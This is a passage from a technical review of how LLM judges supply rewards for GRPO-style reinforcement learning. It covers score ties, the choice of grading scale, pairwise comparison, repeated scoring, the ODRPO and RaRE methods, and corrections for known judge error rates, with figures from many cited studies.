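Invariance also explains why a judge can contribute nothing to a combined reward. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, a policy writes a plan and a second, fixed model uses it to produce an answer. The training method, TraceLift, gives the plan the reward

0.5 · x + 0.5 · s · u.

Here x is 1 if the answer passes its test and 0 if it fails, s is a quality score for the plan between 0 and 1, and u is the gain in the second model's success rate from having the plan. If that rate is q with the plan and q₀ without it, u is q − q₀ on average. Now let a judge supply s and give every plan in the group the same score k. The expected reward is

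0.5 · q + 0.5 · k · (q − q₀) = 0.5 · (1 + k) · q − 0.5 · k · q₀.

For a given prompt, the expected reward is q multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. It therefore ranks the plans exactly as q does.

The experiments came close to this case, because a prompted Qwen2.5-7B judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged plans. Policies trained with this judge solved 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% for policies rewarded only on test results and 54.9% for policies trained with a reward model that had learned to detect flawed plans.

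The paper extends the result to nearly constant scores. This is reasonable here because test results and success rates account for most of the differences in reward between plans. The extension would not hold if the judge score were the whole reward, because GRPO would then magnify a single chance deduction of 0.1 just as it magnifies the lucky 7.

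## How many grades should the judge be offered?

A judge that can only pass or fail a response must give the same score to many responses of different quality, which leaves GRPO with ties. A scale from 0 to 100 lets the judge separate nearly all of them, but the choice between 71 and 72 may have no stable basis, so GRPO can receive score differences that mean nothing.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues measure ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group with identical rewards. The uniformity rate is the share of groups where all responses have the same reward. In the earlier example of six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, the tie rate is 54% (15 of 28 pairs). The group is not uniform, and the advantages are +0.47 for each response scored 0.8, −0.28 for the one scored 0.6 and −2.56 for the one scored 0. The policy learns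 to avoid the worst response but not which of the six tied responses is best.

A finer scale might split those six into 0.78, 0.79 and so on, but this would barely change the advantages, because the response with 0 still accounts for most of the standard deviation. In a group where all eight had earned 0.8, however, a finer scale could raise one response to 0.81, and GRPO would give it the same advantage as if it had scored 1. Extra grades therefore have their largest effect in groups that would otherwise tie completely, whether or not the new difference is real.

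The number of grades per verdict also matters less when the reward combines several verdicts. If a judge gives one overall pass-or-fail verdict and passes 90% of the responses to a prompt, all eight responses pass, and so receive the same reward, 43% of the time. The seven-criterion rubric for the man with acidosis can produce 34 different rewards from yes-or-no verdicts alone.

### True/false against 0 to 10

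Zhang and colleagues used real judges to compare the two kinds of verdict. They trained two small policies on medical or scientific questions, sampling eight responses per question. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger gpt-oss-20b, assessed one rubric criterion per call, returning true or false in some runs and a whole number from 0 to 10 in others. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained policies. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs.

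| Policy | Judge | Verdict | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | True/false | 0.140 ± 0.006 | 0.266 ± 0.004 | 0.371 ± 0.021 | 0.302 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0 to 10 | 0.139 ± 0.007 | 0.255 ± 0.014 | 0.400 ± 0.071 | 0.333 ± 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | gpt-oss-20b | True/false | 0.158 ± 0.014 | 0.280 ± 0.005 | 0.383 ± 0.005 | 0.334 ± 0.006 |
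| Qwen2.5-1.5B | gpt-oss-20b | 0 to 10 | 0.164 ± 0.003 | 0.285 ± 0.006 | 0.402 ± 0.028 | 0.349 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | True/false | 0.260 ± 0.005 | 0.313 ± 0.008 | 0.558 ± 0.006 | 0.516 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0 to 10 | 0.252 ± 0.008 | 0.315 ± 0.004 | 0.555 ± 0.013 | 0.505 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | gpt-oss-20b | True/false | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.522 ± 0.007 |
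| Qwen3-1.7B | gpt-oss-20b | 0 to 10 | 0.269 ± 0.003 | 0.326 ± 0.005 | 0.589 ± 0.014 | 0.520 ± 0.011 |

Ratings gave the higher mean in 10 of the 16 comparisons, 7 of 8 with gpt-oss-20b as the judge but only 3 of 8 with the weaker judge. Most of the gaps are small relative to the spread between runs. Only five exceed the sum of the two standard deviations, and four of those favour ratings. The comparisons are also not independent, since each trained policy was evaluated on two of the tests. In a further check with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge, ratings did better on three of the four test sets.

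The two prompts differ in order as well as scale. The true/false prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, while the rating prompt, as printed, asks for the score first. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of order separately, using true/false verdicts. Giving the verdict first produced the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 cases, including all eight with the weaker judge. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it.

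A fairer comparison is between the ratings and true/false verdicts that also come before the explanation. Ratings still do better in 7 of 8 comparisons with gpt-oss-20b, but they do worse in all 8 with Qwen2.5-3B. The finer scale therefore seems to help only when the judge can use it.

The finer scale did not reliably make the judge more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared each judge's ratings with those of three stronger models. With the finer scale, accuracy fell in all four settings for gpt-oss-20b, the judge whose ratings trained better policies, and rose in three of four for the weaker judge. These accuracies are only loosely comparable because a rating gets partial credit for being close. For example, a 7 counts as 90% correct when the reference is 8.

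The same kind of partial credit inflates the ratings' measured repeatability, which was higher than that of true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings. A judge that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would score 64% on this measure, compared with 50% for random true/false verdicts.

### Do fewer ties explain the gain?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the better policies to finer distinctions between responses. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. But few groups lacked a signal even under the true/false rubric, where tie rates ran from 26% to 38% and only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform.

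The experiment on verdict order is evidence that ties are not the whole explanation. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, giving the verdict first increased ties in all four settings, yet the resulting policies did better on all eight tests. In the most extreme case, when gpt-oss-20b judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing any explanation, 39% of groups were uniform, compared with 6% when it explained first. The policy's test scores were nearly the same, at 0.262 and 0.323 without explanations and 0.261 and 0.321 with them.

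Results from judging all criteria in a single call give some support to the opposite view. With Qwen2.5-3B, the single call raised the share of uniform groups on science questions from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for the other, and scores fell in three of four tests. But it also generally made the judge less accurate, so the added ties may not have caused the lower scores. All these tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting.

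Results from other training experiments differ on how many grades are best. In *CoRPO* (2025), replacing whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 with four grades (−2, −1, 1 and 2) raised the average score over 16 attempts from 0.37 to 0.56 on familiar kinds of task. *CoRPO* attributes the gain to the finer scale having left too much room for minor partial credit. The four grades also leave a gap between −1 and 1, so the experiment changed the spacing of the rewards as well as their number.

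*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) divides a reward between −1 and 1 into two, four, six or eight levels. The average test scores were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8, so the number of levels made almost no difference.

A finer scale did help in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), which trained models on toxicity ratings. Five grades reduced toxicity by 0.242, three grades by 0.225 and two by 0.198. This result may not carry over to GRPO, because the study used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and does not compute advantages within a group.

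These experiments don't identify a best number of grades. The most relevant one favours ratings over true/false verdicts when the judge is capable, by about 0.01 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. (A developer can also break ties without adding grades, by computing an expected score from the judge's token probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that training reward rose earlier with such scores, though a higher reward need not mean better answers.)

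### The case for a third grade

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues for at least three grades on different grounds: pass/fail verdicts can hide changes in the policy. Suppose the judge forms an internal score for each response and passes it if the score exceeds a cutoff τ. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

pass rate = Φ((μ − τ) / σ),

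where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a cutoff of 6, a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, the pass rate is Φ(0.5), or 69%. Now let training move every score half as far again from the cutoff. The mean becomes 7.5 and the standard deviation 3, and the pass rate is still 69%. Every response keeps its verdict, even though the failing responses have become worse.

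A middle grade makes the stretch visible. If the judge calls a criterion partly met for scores between 4 and 6, the share of responses scoring below 4 rises from 7% before the stretch to 12% after it. In general, one cutoff gives only the ratio (μ − τ)/σ, whereas two cutoffs give two equations, which determine both μ and σ. Cole proves the corresponding result for several criteria at once, where pass/fail verdicts can hide a different stretch in each criterion.

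The proof assumes that the scores follow a joint bell curve and that the cutoffs stay fixed during training. Cole tested the idea on policies trained with GRPO and a Qwen3.5-27B judge with seven criteria. He stretched the fitted scores for one criterion at a time, on mathematics and on science problems. None of the 14 stretches could be detected from pass/fail verdicts. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 responses detected a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time, but the test used the exact score distributions before and after the stretch, which a developer would not have. The cutoffs also drifted during training, by about eight times the sampling error on mathematics and five times on science.

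Cole also needed a model of ordinary improvement to distinguish it from suspicious changes. He assumed that one shared quality rises and lifts the grade on each criterion in proportion to that criterion's sensitivity. This model roughly fit the mathematics and science runs, but on HealthBench it predicted the grades worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that varied clinical tasks improve different criteria separately. The model therefore can't be used to interpret grades on open-ended medical answers, where developers are likely to use a judge, though its failure doesn't affect the algebra of the two cutoffs.

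Some problems stay hidden however many grades the judge is offered. If a change in style raises the scores on all criteria in the same proportions as a real improvement would, the verdicts are exactly the same. Cole constructed a case in which two policies received identical grades although their implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. His searches found no such exact match in ordinary training.

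This argument concerns what the grades can reveal to someone monitoring training. The tests measure detection and don't show that three grades train a better policy. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) takes the opposite approach, converting three-way verdicts into two on the grounds that the middle category added noise. Scoring the same responses repeatedly could help a developer choose between the two approaches. If the judge often switches between "partly met" and "fully met" for the same response, merging those grades removes noise and loses little information.

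### Agreement with people

Most research on rating scales compares a judge's scores with people's and does not train a policy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores match in value as well as in order. The correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

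The best scale varied with the task. Agreement was highest on 0 to 100 for rating how similar two sentences were, and on 0 to 10 for open-ended chat answers, though each task had only 25 items. The study tested the range of the scale rather than the number of grades, because raters could use fractions throughout. For example, a rater could express 7.5 out of 10 as 3.75 out of 5.

Unusual ranges can shift scores considerably. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Same Judgment, Different Scores*, 2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on thirteen ranges, then converted the results to a common scale from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, the average score was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10, and 88.3 with 0.3 to 0.7. Across the twelve other ranges, an average of 19.9% of scores on tasks that call for judgment differed by more than ten points from those given on the 0-to-5 range, compared with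 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

In a follow-up test, a range of 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5% of scores by that much. The judge may have given no grade above 7, which converts to 80. A range of 1.3 to 2.04 had a much smaller effect, which fits this explanation because 2 converts to 95. Part of the variation may come from chance or different settings, since the range from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores in one test and 13.8% in another.

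*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested every combination of four scales, three prompts and ten models, and compared the scores with human ratings of single sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Scores on the finer scales, 0 to 1 with decimals and 0 to 100, were slightly closer to the human ratings. The average error per item on these scales was 0.44 points when converted to a seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 for the scales 1 to 7 and −3 to 3.

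Much of the scale's effect came from the range −3 to 3, which made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points, probably because zero reads as "neutral". Without that range, changing the scale moved toxicity scores by only 0.07 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model is the main source of variation. In these rating tasks, however, changing the scale had a slightly larger average effect on bias than changing the model (0.13 points against 0.11), but the model largely determined whether a judge scored too high or too low.

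None of this shows which scale trains the best policy. Suppose people give four responses 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. The intraclass correlation is 0.45, yet GRPO would compute the same advantages from both sets of scores. A judge can also agree well with people across varied items and still fail to rank eight similar answers to one prompt. In the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, the models' agreement with each other on the 0-to-5 scale was 0.944 when all items were pooled, but 0.632 on chat answers and 0.573 on summaries. Averaging six models also removes some of the noise that a single judge call would pass on to training.

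### Scores bunched at the top

A judge offered more grades may not use them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of response pairs tied. If it had spread its scores evenly and independently over those 20 values, only 5% would have tied.

Scores on a three-grade scale can also cluster near the maximum. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to research questions and write reports, a judge marked each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied. The score was about 1, the maximum, in roughly half of cases.

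*CogEvol* (2026) dealt with this by keeping five points but describing the grades more precisely. Its models make slides and interactive web pages for teaching, and judges that can read images score screenshots of the pages. Under the original prompts, which didn't say what an ordinary or a good page looks like, pages by an untrained 27-billion-parameter model averaged 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% received full marks. With each grade tied to a concrete description, the average fell to 3.54 and the share with full marks to 3%.

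Lower scores alone would not help GRPO, because a uniform shift does not affect it. But the rank correlation with human ratings of 128 pages also rose, from 0.672 to 0.741, so the new prompts separated pages better. The 0.741 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the developers used agreement with people to choose among candidate prompts. It also pools pages from eight prompts and two models, so part of the correlation may come from differences between prompts or between models, which GRPO never uses.

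For slides, CogEvol also adds a random number between -0.03 and 0.03 to the advantages, so that a group with identical scores still produces an update. This noise contains no information about quality, and its effect averages out. It does little harm because CogEvol adds it after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would otherwise magnify it.

Ties can also come from the training prompts. When the CogEvol team drew all its slide briefs from one generator, the eight slides for each brief received similar scores, and within 200 steps the policy fell below its starting quality. Restoring a mixture of styles fixed the problem without changing the scale.

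### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

A judge can often tell apart two responses that it scores the same. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* includes 3,662 pairs that tied on the 0-to-100 scale although one response had a better reference score. When GPT-5 compared the two responses in each pair directly, it chose one in 97.9% of cases and was 78.5% accurate.

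In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) found a smaller advantage when two Gemini models judged written descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings. In the table, a tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Scores from 0 to 10 | Direct comparison | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger judge, was slightly better at comparing descriptions but slightly worse at scoring them, because it gave nearly half of the 2,046 descriptions either a 0 or a 9. Ties explain much of the gap between scoring and comparing. When the two scores in a pair differed, they ranked the pair correctly about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. The correct answers came from a hand-written reward that included details missing from the judges' instructions, so all these accuracies are probably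 too low.

Yu converts comparisons into advantages by subtracting each response's losses from its wins and dividing by the number of opponents. In a group of eight without ties, the best response gets +1, the worst gets −1, and neighbouring ranks are 0.29 apart. This ignores the size of the differences, so a response that is far better than the others gets the same advantage as one that barely beats them. Forcing the judge to choose between equally good responses would also produce a full ranking where no difference in quality exists, which is a reason to let it declare a tie.

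Errors on close pairs may still do little harm. In simulated training with about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, the average return fell from 262 to 70 when the errors were spread evenly, but only to 258 when they were concentrated on close pairs. Close pairs carry little information about which actions are better, and errors on them cancel on average.

Comparing responses in pairs takes more judgements than scoring them separately. In an example from *RewardAnything* (2025), ten responses need ten scorings but 45 pairwise comparisons. A group of 16 needs 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that comparison is often more stable than scoring for subtle differences but is sensitive to the order of the responses, so checking both orders is worthwhile. A judge can instead rank the whole group in one call, which in Yu's test was almost as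 accurate as comparing pairs.

Comparing every response with one fixed answer also takes little compute, but the scores can bunch together again. The QUEST developers tried this, using reports by a stronger teacher model as the fixed answers. Their own model lost nearly every comparison early on, so almost all its rewards were zero.

Yu also trained small spacecraft controllers on a judge's rankings, adding a requirement to finish on the left half of the landing pad. In the first attempt, the controllers from every run crashed on every flight, because the descriptions omitted speed and the judge could not distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. With better descriptions, 99% of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27% of all flights landed, compared with 92% when training used error-free comparisons. The judge was right in only 53% of comparisons between closely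 matched crashes, which made up much of early training. Yu did not train a controller on the same judge's 0-to-10 scores, so it is not yet known whether the greater accuracy of comparisons produces a better policy.

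## Can repeated scoring or a different update rule remove the noise?

Averaging repeated scores reduces random noise but not bias. If a judge scores the same response m times and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is the standard deviation of one score divided by √m. Four scorings therefore halve the noise, and 16 cut it to a quarter.

The gain in training is smaller than the halving suggests. When signal and noise have equal variance, GRPO's response to true quality is about 0.71 of its full size with one scoring, 0.89 with four and 0.97 with 16. Averaging hardly helps in a group of equally good responses. GRPO divides the remaining score differences by their standard deviation, so the false advantages are about as large after 40 scorings as after one.

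Scoring new responses can be a better use of the money. Suppose a response costs a to write and b to judge. With S for the variance of true quality and N for the noise variance, the random variation in the average update, for a fixed budget, is roughly proportional to

(S + N/m) · (a + m·b).

If S and N are equal, scoring each response twice is better than scoring it once only when writing a response costs more than twice as much as judging it once. Patel and colleagues note that judging a response often costs more than generating it with the policy.

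They also tested repeated scoring with a real judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose natural randomness they had measured with Kendall's W. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with MaxRL, the rule that divides by the group's mean, and used the most common of 1, 8, 16 or 32 scores as the reward. With one score per response, the trained policy beat its untrained version in 53.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Repeated scoring worked best with 16 scores, at 54.6%, and slightly worse with 32. The gain was only 1.4 percentage points for 16 times as many judge calls, though taking the most common score discards information that an average would keep.

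### Expected scores from token probabilities

A judge that returns only a number computes a probability for every grade before the software draws one. Weighting each grade by its probability gives the expected score, which Lee and colleagues used for direct scoring. If the judge puts 60% on 7, 30% on 8 and 10% on 3, the expected score is 6.9, and it can be calculated from a single call. Single draws have a standard deviation of 1.37, so estimating the 6.9 by averaging drawn grades would take about 190 calls to reach a standard error of 0.1.

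In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the expected score with the judge's most probable score on pairs of responses that people had ranked. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and test sets. Most of the gain came from ties. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, the most probable scores tied for 17% of pairs, and the expected scores picked the better response in 72% of those.

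The method works less well when the judge reasons before scoring, because its probabilities then cluster around the grade that its reasoning supports. For GPT-4o, the average standard deviation of the score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale when it reasoned first. On a second call, the judge might reason differently and give another grade. The expected score from the first call doesn't reflect that variation, so removing this kind of noise still requires several calls.

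In practice, some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and a score such as 10 may take more than one token. The study measured only how well the judges ranked responses and did not train a policy.

### Splitting a score into thresholds

Patel and colleagues accept that the scores are noisy and change how the algorithm uses them. Their rule, ODRPO (Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization), turns each score from 1 to 10 into ten pass/fail results: at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to at least 10. A score of 7 passes the first seven thresholds and fails the last three. If a share μ_k of the group passes threshold k, a response's advantage at that threshold is

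A_i^(k) = (c_i^(k) − μ_k) / √(μ_k(1 − μ_k)),

where c_i^(k) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A threshold that every response passes, or that none does, contributes nothing. The response's total advantage is the sum over all ten thresholds.

With scores of 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, only two thresholds separate the responses. Six of the eight responses reach 7, so a pass at that threshold gives +0.58 and a fail gives −1.73. Two reach 8, so a pass there gives +1.73 and a fail gives −0.58. The totals are +2.31 for an 8, 0 for a 7 and −2.31 for a 6. The gap between an 8 and a 6 is therefore 4.62, compared with 2.83 in GRPO.

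Now suppose the judge misreads one of the 7s as a 1. This error is realistic because the judge's instructions in this experiment told it to give the lowest score to any response that broke one of five requirements. The standard deviation of the scores rises from 0.71 to 2.11, and GRPO's gap between an 8 and a 6 falls to 0.95. ODRPO's gap hardly changes, at 4.37, because the misreading mostly affects thresholds 2 to 6, which all the other responses pass.

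The misread response fares much worse under ODRPO. It is the only response to fail those five thresholds, which costs it 2.65 at each, and its total is −15.1, compared with −2.49 in GRPO. Two further steps determine how much harm this does. The first is a weight for each threshold:

w_k = √k · (0.1 + 4μ_k(1 − μ_k)).

This "Gini" weight is larger for high thresholds and for thresholds that about half the group passes. A second version, Gini-Median, further reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median score. The other step, batch normalisation, rescales the finished advantages by their standard deviation across all 512 responses in the batch.

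| Rule | Gap between an 8 and a 6, accurate scores | Same gap, one 7 misread as 1 | Advantage of the misread response | Gap after normalisation, if every group has such a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.83 | 0.95 | −2.49 | 0.95 |
| ODRPO, unweighted | 4.62 | 4.37 | −15.10 | 0.74 |
| ODRPO, Gini | 10.75 | 11.22 | −18.91 | 1.37 |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median | 10.75 | 11.22 | −11.13 | 1.94 |

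If only one of the 64 groups in a batch contains the misreading and the rest look like the accurate example, unweighted ODRPO has a gap of 2.46 in the affected group after normalisation, which also shrinks the gaps in the other groups by 8%. But if every group contains a misreading, unweighted ODRPO does worse than GRPO, because the extreme negative advantages dominate the batch. The weights prevent this in the example.

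ODRPO does not protect against smaller errors. If the judge swaps a 6 and an 8, the two responses swap advantages, as in GRPO. A response that scores 7 by chance among seven 6s still gets an advantage of +2.65 before weighting.

### What ODRPO achieved

Patel and colleagues trained two policies on UltraFeedback with the same noisy judge. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the standard rule's result first, then that of ODRPO with Gini-Median weights. FACTS measures whether answers stick to a supplied document, and IFEval uses simple rules to check whether responses follow explicit instructions.

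| Policy and standard rule | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.190 → 0.200 | 0.569 → 0.581 | 0.648 → 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 0.142 → 0.163 | 0.532 → 0.572 | 0.661 → 0.644 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.122 → 0.130 | 0.553 → 0.564 | 0.652 → 0.652 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 0.117 → 0.133 | 0.553 → 0.560 | 0.643 → 0.664 |

Across both kinds of weights, ODRPO did better in all 16 comparisons on FACTS and AlpacaEval, which language models grade. On IFEval it did better in four comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. The consistent direction on FACTS and AlpacaEval is better evidence than any single gain, because most of the gains are about a point and Patel and colleagues report no repeated runs. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 55% has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

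The weights made less difference than the worked example suggests. With GRPO-style normalisation, unweighted ODRPO averaged 0.478 over the three benchmarks, between Gini (0.475) and Gini-Median (0.481), and scored higher than both on AlpacaEval. Extreme misreadings may therefore have been too rare to matter much.

Noise reduction is also unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If it did, ODRPO's lead should shrink once majority voting removes most of the noise. But ODRPO with Gini-Median weights led MaxRL by 4.0 points on AlpacaEval with one score per response, and with 32 scores it reached 59.8%, more than five points above MaxRL's best result. Part of the benefit probably comes from ODRPO's greater emphasis on high scores, which would also help with a noiseless judge. However, reward dropped suddenly partway through training in the ordinary GRPO run but not in the ODRPO runs, which is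 consistent with ODRPO limiting the effect of outliers.

Patel and colleagues also prove that GRPO with more than two grades does not, in general, follow the gradient of any single objective, whereas unweighted ODRPO does. They acknowledge that batch normalisation breaks this property, so the proof doesn't cover the policies they trained.

Replacing rewards with their ranks, as *GOPO* (2026) does, also limits an outlier's influence. On a chat dataset, a Qwen3-8B policy trained this way matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 125, and GPT-5 preferred its answers to the final GRPO policy's in 53% of comparisons. On a summarisation task, a smaller policy also matched GRPO's final reward early, but its answers won only 50% of comparisons. The rewards came from a trained reward model with no added noise, so the experiments didn't test the method with a judge that scores the same text differently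 each time.

### Two judges instead of one

Averaging scores from different judges can reduce errors that repeated calls to one judge would preserve, but only to the extent that the judges make different errors. The nine judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey were worth about two independent votes, so averaging their scores would reduce the standard deviation of the error to about 71% of a single judge's, compared with 33% for nine independent judges.

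Liu and colleagues tested this in training on medical questions. They trained a policy under each of their five judges and also combined pairs of judges using a method they call RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), which adds confidence weights and a filter for disagreement.

To set the weights, the program computes each judge's expected score and variance V from the judge's token probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5. The judge's weight is 1/(1 + V). If one judge puts all its probability on 4, its weight is 1. If another puts half on 2 and half on 4, it has an expected score of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined score is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or about 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

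The filter, which is the disagreement limit described earlier, drops a response from the update when the judges' ratings differ too much. For medical questions, the threshold was 30% of the range.

The table gives HealthBench scores from two graders. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, was also a training judge, so Liu and colleagues regraded most of the policies with a model from another family.

| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
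|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini + DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini + DeepSeek, average and filter | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek + GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek + GPT-4o-mini, weights and filter | 0.364 | 0.355 |

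Changing only the judge moved the score by 0.043, about half of the gain over the untrained policy from training with the best single judge. The policy trained on the plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored between the policies trained on each alone, and much closer to the weaker one. The policy trained with confidence weights but no filter scored below both single-judge policies. The full method scored highest under both graders, and its judge fees were $4.46 per run, including $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini.

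It is hard to say how much of this is due to the filter. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek was used only to identify disagreements, the score was 0.342, practically the same as without a filter. With whole-number ratings instead of confidence-weighted ones, the filtered DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair scored only 0.295. Changing the limit on disagreement also had erratic effects. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 when the filter dropped 2% of responses, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would lower the score when dropping 5% raises it. Differences between training runs may be responsible, and the published intervals for these scores, about 0.02 either way, don't include them because they reflect only the choice of test prompts.

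The result on science questions was weaker. On GPQA-Diamond, with five training runs per method, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant.

RaRE mostly acts on lasting differences between judges, which are closer to bias than to random noise. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter dropped about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those. One dropped response argued that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Weighting the ratings by confidence would not have corrected this error, because GPT-4o-mini's confidence was high. The filter kept the policy from learning from this response, but it also discarded DeepSeek's correct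 low rating.

A filter based on disagreement between two judges cannot detect a bias they share. Average answer length rose from 1,610 characters to 4,260 in the policy trained under DeepSeek and 3,869 in the one trained under GPT-4o-mini. Answer length can also change which judge looks best. The policy trained under gpt-oss-120b scored 0.322 when it could finish its answers. On the 1,000-prompt subset, where the test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, it scored 0.208, below the untrained policy's 0.266.

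### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a pass/fail judge errs, a formula can undo the average effect of the errors. With a false-positive rate p, a false-negative rate n and J = 1 − p − n, El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict, 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (verdict − p) / J.

Suppose the judge passes 20% of wrong responses (p = 0.2) and fails 10% of correct ones (n = 0.1). The corrected reward is then 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a fail. Correct responses average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, or 1, and wrong responses average 0, which are the rewards a perfect judge would give.

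This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO cancels it completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use it mainly with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO still subtracts the group's mean, which removes the shift. If p and n are the same for every prompt, as in their experiments, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which restores the average size of the signal but enlarges the noise by the same factor.

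This affects how to interpret the reported gains. The experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor. The remaining effect is mainly a weaker KL penalty relative to the reward, which a developer could also get by lowering β. El Mansouri and colleagues did not report a comparison with lowering β.

For GRPO itself, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect judge's verdicts would have. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the known error rates should produce. This variance estimate is right on average but unreliable in small groups. Suppose one response out of five passes under the same judge. Five wrong responses would produce one false pass on average, so the one pass is no evidence that any response is correct, but the correction doubles the passing response's advantage from 2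 to 4.

To estimate p and n, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong. On GSM8K this gave 747 correct and 747 incorrect solutions, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence.

With randomly injected errors, the correction raised Dr. GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K at every noise level, by 0.7 to 8.0 points for Qwen3-0.6B and by 3.6 to 15.5 for Llama-3.2-1B. In three of the five Llama settings, the corrected run scored higher than the run with no errors, 71.0% against 65.7% in the best case. Removing noise cannot explain why a corrected run would beat an error-free one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but chance or the changed balance with the KL penalty could also explain the result.

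With trained reward models in place of injected errors, the gains with Dr. GRPO were 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 in programming. The paper also tested the correction in standard GRPO without the adjusted standard deviation, which should leave training unchanged because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction. Accuracy instead fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Since runs that should be equivalent differed by as much as 3.7 points, most of the gains with trained reward models could be due to chance.

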